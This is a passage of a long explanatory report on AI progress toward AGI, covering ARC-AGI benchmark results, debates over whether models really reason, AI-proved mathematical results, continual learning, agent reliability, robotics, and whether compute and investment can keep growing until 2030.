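ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. Solving a puzzle might involve applying one rule after another, or reading a small shape as a symbol for what to do with a larger one. Each puzzle takes people about five minutes. The Foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable, but the average test-taker scored only 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

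AI passed that average within about a year. The early scores and costs below come from ARC Prize's comparison of reasoning models and its 2025 results.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with extra software | 54% | About $30 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | $0.04 |
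| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | Not listed |

Small teams also caught up. In the annual ARC Prize competition, programs must run on limited hardware without an internet connection. The 2025 winner scored 24% at about $0.20 a puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

### Whether developers bought the skill

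Chollet's argument about chess programs also applies to these scores. If developers can make a program good at chess by giving it enough data, they can do the same for ARC puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights, tiny by current standards, that trained only on ARC data and can do nothing but solve ARC puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, more than the average person in the New York study, but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

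The Foundation believes the large models have had similar training, whether or not their developers intended it. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

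*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the more basic objection that the tests may measure skill at one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. This is largely right for ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Low scores were good evidence that a system couldn't reason abstractly, but high scores are weaker evidence that it can.

### ARC-AGI-3

The Foundation's third test, released in March 2026, was meant to be much harder to prepare for. It consists of 135 small video games with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few keys and a pointer, but must find out by experiment what these controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and anything that resembled an existing game.

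The score depends on how many moves the AI takes as well as whether it completes the level. If a person needs h moves for a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, capped at 1. An AI that takes ten times as many moves as a person therefore gets 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that h is the number of moves taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. Only moves in the game count, so reasoning between them doesn't lower the score, however long it takes.

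When the test launched, people could solve every game and every leading model scored below 1%. Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores then rose rapidly in less than six months.

| Date | Model | Standard set-up | With the company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
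| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ so much because of what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes after each move. With OpenAI's features switched on, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score had puzzled the company because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks.

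Chollet accepted this kind of help because any customer can use the features and OpenAI did not design them for his test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That seems fair, since people would also do badly at a game if they forgot their reasoning after every move. Software written for one particular game is different. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the software's designers knew and zero on one they did not.

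Astra also surprised the test's makers at ARC Prize, who had expected AI to need far more moves than people even when it won. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they report that it used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It worked out the rules of each game and recorded them in its own algebraic shorthand. When the testers let it run code, it wrote separate programs for navigating a maze, fighting its guards and predicting their patrols.

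The 99.9% run was expensive, though, at about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

Companies may have trained for this test as well. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its result on this test with its result on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less over its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks one would expect this pattern from training on similar games.

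OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people may later say AGI was created around the time of this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work lacks.

### Two experiments that seemed to show shallow reasoning

Two studies by Apple researchers convinced many people that language models only imitate reasoning. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. A system that understands a problem should do about equally well on every version. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals. Weaker models' scores fell much further when the problems were made longer. Adding two clauses reduced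 the score of Google's small Gemma 2 model from 79% to 42%, while OpenAI's o1-preview stayed near 94%.

The most striking results came from adding a true but irrelevant remark to a math problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't change the total of 190, but several models subtracted the five. Remarks like this lowered scores by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview.

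Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in 2025 that many of the smaller drops could be due to chance, and that the new versions often had larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. Neither point explains why models got the kiwi problem wrong. They may have learned to use every number in a problem, as pupils often do, because the details in school problems nearly always matter. Later reasoning models get the kiwi problem right, but this is weak evidence of better reasoning because the problem is now famous and may have been in their training data.

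The second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made steadily harder, including the Tower of Hanoi, Marcus's favourite example. The reasoning models did no better than ordinary language models on easy versions. They did better on moderately hard ones, but beyond a certain difficulty both failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct method hardly helped.

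Rare slips could explain part of this. Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found two further problems. The longest solutions exceeded the amount of text the models could produce, and some models stated this in their output and stopped. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat has to carry several pairs of people across under certain rules, had no solution, but the study counted the models' failure to solve them as errors.

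Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the experiments with only solvable river crossings, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages. So the models of 2025 had a real weakness in carrying out long procedures by hand, though a smaller one than the headlines suggested.

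Neither experiment is good evidence about AI systems in late 2026. A model that cannot keep track of a few hundred moves could not have produced this year's mathematical proofs, many of which are far longer and much less repetitive.

### From difficult exam questions to open problems

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each problem may take an expert hours or days, but has a definite answer that a program can check. When the test came out in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. The best score rose to about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, much higher than forecasters had expected. On Tier 4, the hardest part, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化*.

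OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, so one might suspect that its models had an unfair advantage on the benchmark. Open problems don't raise this suspicion because nobody knew the answers beforehand.

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. On a finer grid, it can have more. With a spacing of one fifth of a unit, a point has twelve such neighbours, four along the rows and columns and eight diagonally, because 3² + 4² = 5². With a spacing of 1/√325, it has 24, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three different ways (1 + 324, 36 + 289 and 100 + 225).

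Other numbers give even more neighbours but require a larger grid, so the number of neighbours grows very slowly as the number of points, n, increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, for any positive ε, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong by showing that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, there are arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The grid works well because each point (a, b) can be treated as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, so counting a point's neighbours means counting the numbers of this kind that have a given size. The model replaced these numbers with more complicated number systems of ever higher dimension, which contain far more numbers of equal size, and projected the resulting points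 onto a plane.

The hard part was showing that suitable number systems exist. The model's proof did this with infinite class field towers, a 1960s construction from algebraic number theory that has no obvious connection to distances between points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported at the time.

This is abstract reasoning by ordinary standards. The proof identifies the property that makes a grid good, finds other objects that have more of it, and applies a method from one part of mathematics to another. All the ingredients were already in the literature, and presumably in the model's training data, but mathematicians had access to the same literature for decades and had mostly believed the conjecture.

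The Jacobian conjecture says that if a transformation defined by polynomials stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial transformation can undo it. By July 2026, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved it with a three-dimensional counterexample, a transformation that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place. Anyone can check the counterexample by multiplying out the polynomials, even if they doubt that AI understands mathematics. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is extremely quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

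The Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Its truth limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so their proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the unit distance result. It still shows that AI can contribute to reasoning at the highest level people have reached.

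### Settling a question and thinking of it

Demis Hassabis has argued that coming up with a deep conjecture is much harder than settling one. Bernhard Riemann came up with his while trying to count primes. He found that the count depended on the zeros of a seemingly unrelated function, and guessed where they all were. Mathematicians then spent more than 150 years on the guess because so much else turned out to follow from it. All three results from 2026 answered questions that people had already asked and recognised as important.

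Computers can produce conjectures. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated many about networks, and mathematicians published proofs of some of them. None was remotely as deep as the Riemann hypothesis. Training AI to produce deeper conjectures is also hard, because a proof checker can check whether a statement is true but not whether it is interesting, and mathematicians may need decades to find out. ARC Prize's next target is the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test this ability, which the organisers call the "invention gap".

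Hassabis's objection is strong against his own definition of AGI, which includes everything the best human minds have done. It matters less for strong AI as most forecasts define it, because hardly any accountant, engineer or even professional mathematician ever poses a conjecture that deep. However, many jobs involve a modest version of the same skill, such as noticing that a client has asked the wrong question, and AI researchers need more of it when they decide what to study.

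Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a different objection in September 2026. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A good proof normally teaches people why something is true and gives them methods for other problems. If companies pursue famous theorems for prestige, mathematics may gain answers without much insight. The Korean broadcaster SBS reports in *수백 년 된 난제들이 무너진다* that mathematicians now use AI to help them understand the enormous proofs that AI has produced.

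The medallists' statement is about what mathematics is for and does not claim that AI cannot reason. A correct new proof requires reasoning whether or not people learn much from it. But the statement bears on the wider forecast. When someone solves a hard problem, others usually infer that the person can also explain the solution, judge its importance and decide what to do next, because those abilities go together in people. A FrontierMath score gives little information about whether they go together in AI.

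### Which claims of a gap survive

Systems built on language models can now do more than repeat or blend what they have memorised. They find the rules of games that nobody has described to them, and they have proved theorems that were in no textbook. Their reasoning also does not necessarily break down on long or difficult problems. Progress quickly overtook even careful sceptics. The Foundation's April 2026 ARC-AGI-3 paper described highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovations as "still well outside our reach". Within five months, a model was learning the benchmark's games in fewer moves than people.

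A large gap remains by Chollet's full definition, though, because his formula also counts experience from before the test. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need hundreds of thousands of years to read the text that the largest models train on. Astra learns a new game in very few moves, but it does so after training on more data than any person could take in, so overall it is still a much less efficient learner than a child. As with LeCun's point about learner drivers, this matters mainly in fields that don't have that much data.

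It is also unclear how well AI systems can reason about unfamiliar kinds of problem. The Foundation argued in the same paper that reasoning models work well only where they have plenty of background knowledge and a program can check their answers exactly. Astra's result weakens the part about knowledge, since the games require almost none. But a player can still see when a level is over, and Ning's test suggests that at least one leading model was much better at familiar combinations of rules than at new ones.

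Models took five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, about fifteen months at most on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. But each time the test changed, the best models scored close to zero at first and reached high scores only after companies had seen the new format. Scores close to zero on ARC-AGI-4 when it comes out would be good evidence that the leading models' abstract reasoning still depends on preparation for each kind of task. A high score in the first week would be strong evidence that it no longer does.

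## Learning from experience, reliability and physical skill

Now that AI systems score highly on tests of reasoning, people who doubt that strong AI is close mostly point to other weaknesses. Today's models don't learn lastingly from their work, and they need far more data than people do to acquire a skill. They also fail too often on long jobs, and robots still struggle with housework. When researchers list what AGI still lacks, continual learning often comes first, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*

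### Why models stop learning at release

A language model can learn something lasting only while its developer is changing its weights, and developers normally stop changing them when they release the model. Millions of people use copies of the same weights, so training them on one customer's work would change the model for everyone else. A separate model for each customer would avoid this but cost much more to run.

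Changing a model's weights also undermines its earlier test results. After release, a model accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing these is a bigger drawback of further training than the computing time it takes. It proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file, which stores each weight as one of 16 rounded values. But learning changes how a model behaves, so the old results may no longer describe it even if the file is identical.

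### What notes can replace

Developers give the model text to read instead of changing its weights. Agent software can save notes between sessions. A long context window, the text a model can use at once, can hold hundreds of pages. A retrieval system can search a company's documents and add the relevant passages to the context. This may be enough for facts. A one-line note that invoices above €5,000 need a second signature works as well as having learned the rule.

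Written lessons can improve an agent's work too. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with fixed weights a store of lessons drawn from feedback. On 23 of its tasks, with four attempts at each, the model Mistral Large succeeded twice without the store and 22 times with it. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 successes to 19. Even with the store, both models failed more than three-quarters of their 92 attempts.

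Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that skills are harder to write down. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one attempt and gives the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Summaries also leave things out. Patel found that Claude Code, a programming agent, often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

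A model could keep the full record of its work instead, but this takes a lot of memory. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for every token it reads. Six months in an office is roughly 1,000 hours, so at 2,000 words an hour the record would need at least 640 gigabytes. The model's weights, which hold what it learned from 15 trillion tokens, need only 140 gigabytes. An hour of video uses about a million tokens, so six months of video would need about 320 terabytes. Newer designs compress this memory heavily, and some researchers expect six months of work to fit eventually. Patel doubts this would be enough, because people get better at a job by turning experience into general intuitions and forgetting most of the details.

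### Teaching a model without erasing what it knows

Further training adjusts the same weights that encode the model's existing knowledge and skills. The penalty usually covers only the new examples, so an adjustment that lowers it can damage an old skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that it gets worse as language models grow. One of the two common remedies the paper describes is rehearsal, which mixes old examples, or examples the model generates, into the new training data.

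The other remedy, a low-rank update, limits how much training can change the model. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights contains 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 update keeps these fixed and adds the product of two smaller tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Training adjusts only the smaller tables, which contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

These updates reduce forgetting without preventing it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small model 20 invented facts, one after another, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then tested the model on the earlier facts. Some questions required using a fact, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid. The model answered 1% of these questions correctly when each lesson repeated the same sentence in two formats, and 46% when each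 lesson consisted of 24 varied examples.

O'Neill and colleagues found that varying the lessons on later facts raised retention of an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while varying the lesson on the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. Some of the forgetting was a loss of access to information the model still held. Even when the model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact, it usually still gave the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it had before the lesson.

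Patel considers on-policy self-distillation a promising solution. At the end of a long session, a model has useful experience in its context. A copy without that context attempts the task, and the training program compares two sets of probabilities at every step:

p(next token | task) and p(next token | task + what the model learned in the session)

It adjusts the copy's weights to bring the first set closer to the second. The copy gradually learns to act as if it remembered the session, and nobody has to score its work.

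In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, related methods kept 27% to 31% of the earlier facts usable after 20 lessons, compared with 13% for distillation from answers written in advance. Direct training on varied examples did better than either. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a sequence of three unrelated subjects. Only a form of self-distillation finished at or above its starting score in all three. Rewriting the model's instructions produced a rapid gain in finance, but nearly all of it disappeared when the model moved on to biology.

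In the same comparison, self-distillation did poorly at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning did this best, but it was sensitive to errors in the scoring. A model that learns on the job has to update outdated facts without losing what is still true, and no method in the comparison did both well. These experiments used models with four or eight billion weights, which are small by current standards, and the leading companies may have better unpublished methods.

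Some products already learn from use. The code editor Cursor uses more than 400 million requests a day to update the model behind its suggestions. But every request gives the same kind of feedback, which is whether programmers accept a suggested edit. Learning how one office works from a few months of experience is much harder.

### How Patel and Karpathy changed their minds

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He thought that if AI progress stopped, existing systems would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, because they could do many tasks but couldn't improve at a job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with Patel about this inability to improve, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more optimistic. In *Thoughts on AI progress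 (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected real AGI within a decade or two.

Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder and the former head of AI at Tesla, expressed a similar view when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) reports his prediction that agents would take about a decade to work properly. He meant agents that a manager could treat almost like employees or interns (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). He thought existing agents were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer well and did not remember what people told them. According to Fortune (2025), he described his timeline as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions.

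The interview caused a stir in an industry that expected AGI soon, but Karpathy changed his mind about programming agents within months. He concluded that they had crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December 2025, The Decoder reported. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he describes an agent that built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. Anthropic hired him in May 2026 to work on AI that improves itself, according to Doom Debates' *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*. However, better programming agents do not show that continual learning is any closer.

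Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He still thinks the learning gap is real. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". His forecast changed because he now expects automated AI researchers to close the gap.

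A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site had already called this kind of plan circular, because it relies on systems that lack human-like learning to discover how human-like learning works. But an inventor can build a machine with abilities the inventor lacks. Researchers can also measure progress, for example by counting how many hours a model needs to master a new video game. The plan could still fail if the discovery depends on the kind of judgement that current models lack. Kokotajlo, in his conversation with Patel and Erdil, expects weaknesses such as the need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly once research is fully automated.

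### How much data a skill takes

A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train leading models. Even ten trillion is 50,000 times that amount. The gap is also large for individual skills. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with reinforcement learning can attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

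Larger models need less data, but size alone cannot close this gap. In a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, a model with N weights, trained on D tokens, has an average prediction penalty of

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where E, A and B are constants. If a developer divides the computing budget between N and D in the best way, the term with N is about 0.82 times the term with D. An infinitely large model would have no N term, so it could reach the same penalty with less data. The saving is a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

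Evolution surely helps people learn quickly, but the objection that it's the only reason they do is weak, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information and can't contain anything like a model's training data. Commenters on Patel's essay raised a better objection, that prediction penalties are a poor measure of learning. People would do much worse than models at guessing the next word, and a small fall in the penalty might make a model much quicker to learn other things. Models can already learn quickly from what is in their context, as their success at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games shows, but they lose what they learned when the session ends.

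The need for data matters most where a model can't practise. Developers can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming problem and reinforce whatever works, but Amazon would block a thousand agents from practising on its real checkout page, so developers have to build imitation websites. Patel thinks this partly explains why computer use has improved more slowly than programming. Building a business or winning an election is even harder to practise, because each attempt takes months or years and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed. A model could perhaps rehearse in a simulation it builds itself, which Patel calls "dreaming", but he considers this much more speculative than self-distillation.

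### Uneven ability

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% on the psychometric scale of Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025. GPT-5 earned the full ten points in both mathematics and reading and writing, but seven for on-the-spot reasoning, four for visual processing and none for storing long-term memories. Reasoning has improved a great deal since then, so a current model would almost certainly score higher overall, but it could not exceed 90% without storing long-term memories.

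Models were also still failing at some simple tasks in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Several stronger models have come out since, so this figure may be out of date. A developer could probably fix clock reading by training a model on a few million pictures of clocks. That would raise the score without showing that the model had become better at learning, and other gaps that nobody had thought to test might remain.

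### When 80% is not enough

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can be very useful or worthless, depending on what happens when it fails. A programmer who uses one to write code has to check all of the code and rewrite the fifth that is wrong. If checking takes a tenth as long as writing the code would, the agent saves 70% of the programmer's time. If checking takes 80% as long, the agent saves nothing.

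Sometimes nobody can check the work before it has consequences. Suppose that a success is worth v, a failure costs L, and the agent succeeds with probability p. It is worth using only if

p × v > (1 − p) × L

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is worth using only if a failure does at most four times as much harm as a success does good. At 99% reliability, a failure can do up to 99 times as much. Reliability of 80% might be enough for drafting advertisements, but not for paying suppliers or adjusting a patient's medication.

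Stanford HAI found that agents were failing about one in three attempts on structured tests in early 2026. On professional tests in tax, mortgages, corporate finance and law, models scored between 60% and 90%. Agents fail more often on long tasks, and OpenAI's still fail more than half the time on research tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. These agents save researchers time, but a company couldn't rely on them to run a research project alone.

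Reliability depends partly on continual learning. New employees usually stop making a mistake after someone corrects them. An agent with fixed weights can avoid repeating one only if the correction is in its notes and it applies the note at the right moment. Wiblin lists the nature of the gap between tidy tests and messy real work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

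### Physical skill

HLMI, full automation of labour and AGI as Hassabis defines it all require physical skill, but strong AI, in the sense of matching people at all cognitive tasks, does not. Slow progress in robots' physical skill can therefore delay HLMI without delaying strong AI.

Robots do far better in predictable surroundings than in homes. Stanford HAI reports a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench's simulated object-handling tasks, but only 12% on real household tasks. Hardware probably isn't the main obstacle. According to Patel, a person can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control, but AI still can't do complex, open-ended jobs with these robots after training on millions of hours of demonstrations.

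Driving is the main exception. By early 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in five US cities, and China's Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, 175% more than the year before. Most of these services operate in good weather, and remote operators can take over when necessary. Developing driverless cars also took enormous amounts of data and many years of work, which companies would find hard to repeat for every manual trade.

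Even so, forecasters have become much more optimistic about robots. Sarma and colleagues at RAND note that the forecast time until AGI on Metaculus has fallen from about 50 years to five, even for definitions that include robotics.

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that AGI would take another three decades and that even reasoning models lacked animal intelligence. In November 2026 he predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

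Many commercial games last dozens of hours and require quick reactions, planning and memory of earlier events, so beating any of them would be a much broader achievement than solving ARC-AGI-3's small puzzles. If an AI beat a newly released game in about as many hours as a person, it would show that it can learn efficiently, whereas needing millions of attempts would show mainly that games are easy to practise. Laundry is a good test of physical skill because cloth rarely lies the same way twice, but a robot that folds shirts quickly and drops one in five still couldn't work in a hotel. Erdil himself expects full automation much later than these two milestones.

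### Which weaknesses have a measurable trend

Extrapolating a trend requires at least two results from comparable tests, and only some of these weaknesses have them. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% by early 2026, within six percentage points of human accuracy. METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that agents can finish provide a longer record. The record for reliability at a high standard is weaker, because the 80% time horizon estimated from OpenAI's research tasks barely changed between March and October. The number of driverless rides is increasing quickly, but it reflects how widely companies use the technology as well as how good it is.

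The clock and household-robot figures are single readings, so they give no rate of improvement. The psychometric scale has two readings, but both predate the progress of 2026. Patel sees no clear evidence that models have become much more efficient at learning during training, as opposed to getting better data. Continual learning has no established measure for the leading models. Nobody can extrapolate from a small model's score of 46% on 20 invented facts to an assistant that learns a job over six months, so forecasts of when AI will do that depend on judgement about future research.

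## Whether progress can keep its pace until 2031

Progress in AI has come from more computing power, more data and better algorithms, and investment has grown fast enough to pay for them. All of these can probably keep growing at recent rates until about 2030, but not for long after that. Much therefore depends on whether AI becomes good at AI research before the other sources of progress slow down.

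### Chips and electricity

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. That is faster than the peak rates Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives for mobile phones in the 1980s (twofold a year) and human genome sequencing between 2008 and 2015 (3.3-fold a year).

In that 2024 analysis, Epoch AI examined four things that could stop the growth before 2030: electric power, chip manufacturing, data and the "latency wall". The latency wall exists because training steps must run one after another. More chips can do more work in each step, but signals still need time to travel through the model and between the chips, which limits how many steps fit into a few months. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations could be feasible by 2030, as The Decoder reported. That is 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, an increase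 about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that existing trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue until 2030.

Supplying enough electricity is one of the hardest parts of keeping up the pace. If the trend of early 2025 continues, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, as quoted on the Longterm Wiki.

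Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished Colossus, which draws about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a site of more than a gigawatt takes one to three years to build, and Meta's Hyperion, at over 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four or five years. At fourfold a year, compute grows tenfold every 20 months. If each tenfold increase took a year longer, growth would fall to about 2.4-fold a year.

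AI chip sales are already growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run kept growing fourfold a year, its share of the world's new chips would rise about tenfold in five years. Companies can allow that while the share is small, but they also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

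### Money

Spending for the next few years looks fairly secure. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

The growth rate of spending is much harder to sustain. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is 1.8 times their 2025 total, which Tom's Hardware put at about $410 billion. Five more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to $14 trillion, nearly half the current size of the US economy. So spending growth will have to slow before the end of the five-year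 window unless AI has begun to transform the economy by then.

If spending stayed level, the computing power sold each year would still grow, because chips keep improving. If 1.8 times the money buys 2.5 times the computing power, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much as a year earlier, so the computing power sold would grow about 1.4-fold a year. This figure is rough, since these four companies are not the only buyers and don't spend only on chips.

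Revenue could postpone the slowdown. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. But a company's growth usually slows as it gets larger, and Todd treats whether Anthropic can keep up its rate as the crucial question.

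The AI100 panel took a less favourable view. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel's November 2026 report concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way", because the effect isn't visible in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. Revenue can grow very fast and still be far too small to cover the investment. Investors are paying for income they expect later, and if they lost confidence, compute could stop growing long before electricity ran out. Epoch AI lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend. Local opposition is also growing. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

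### Running out of text

The panel also found that developers are running short of new, high-quality data. A standard rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate when this becomes a problem. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a training budget goes furthest when the model trains on about 20 tokens for every weight. Training takes about six operations per weight and token. If D is the number of tokens, the compute C is therefore

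C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

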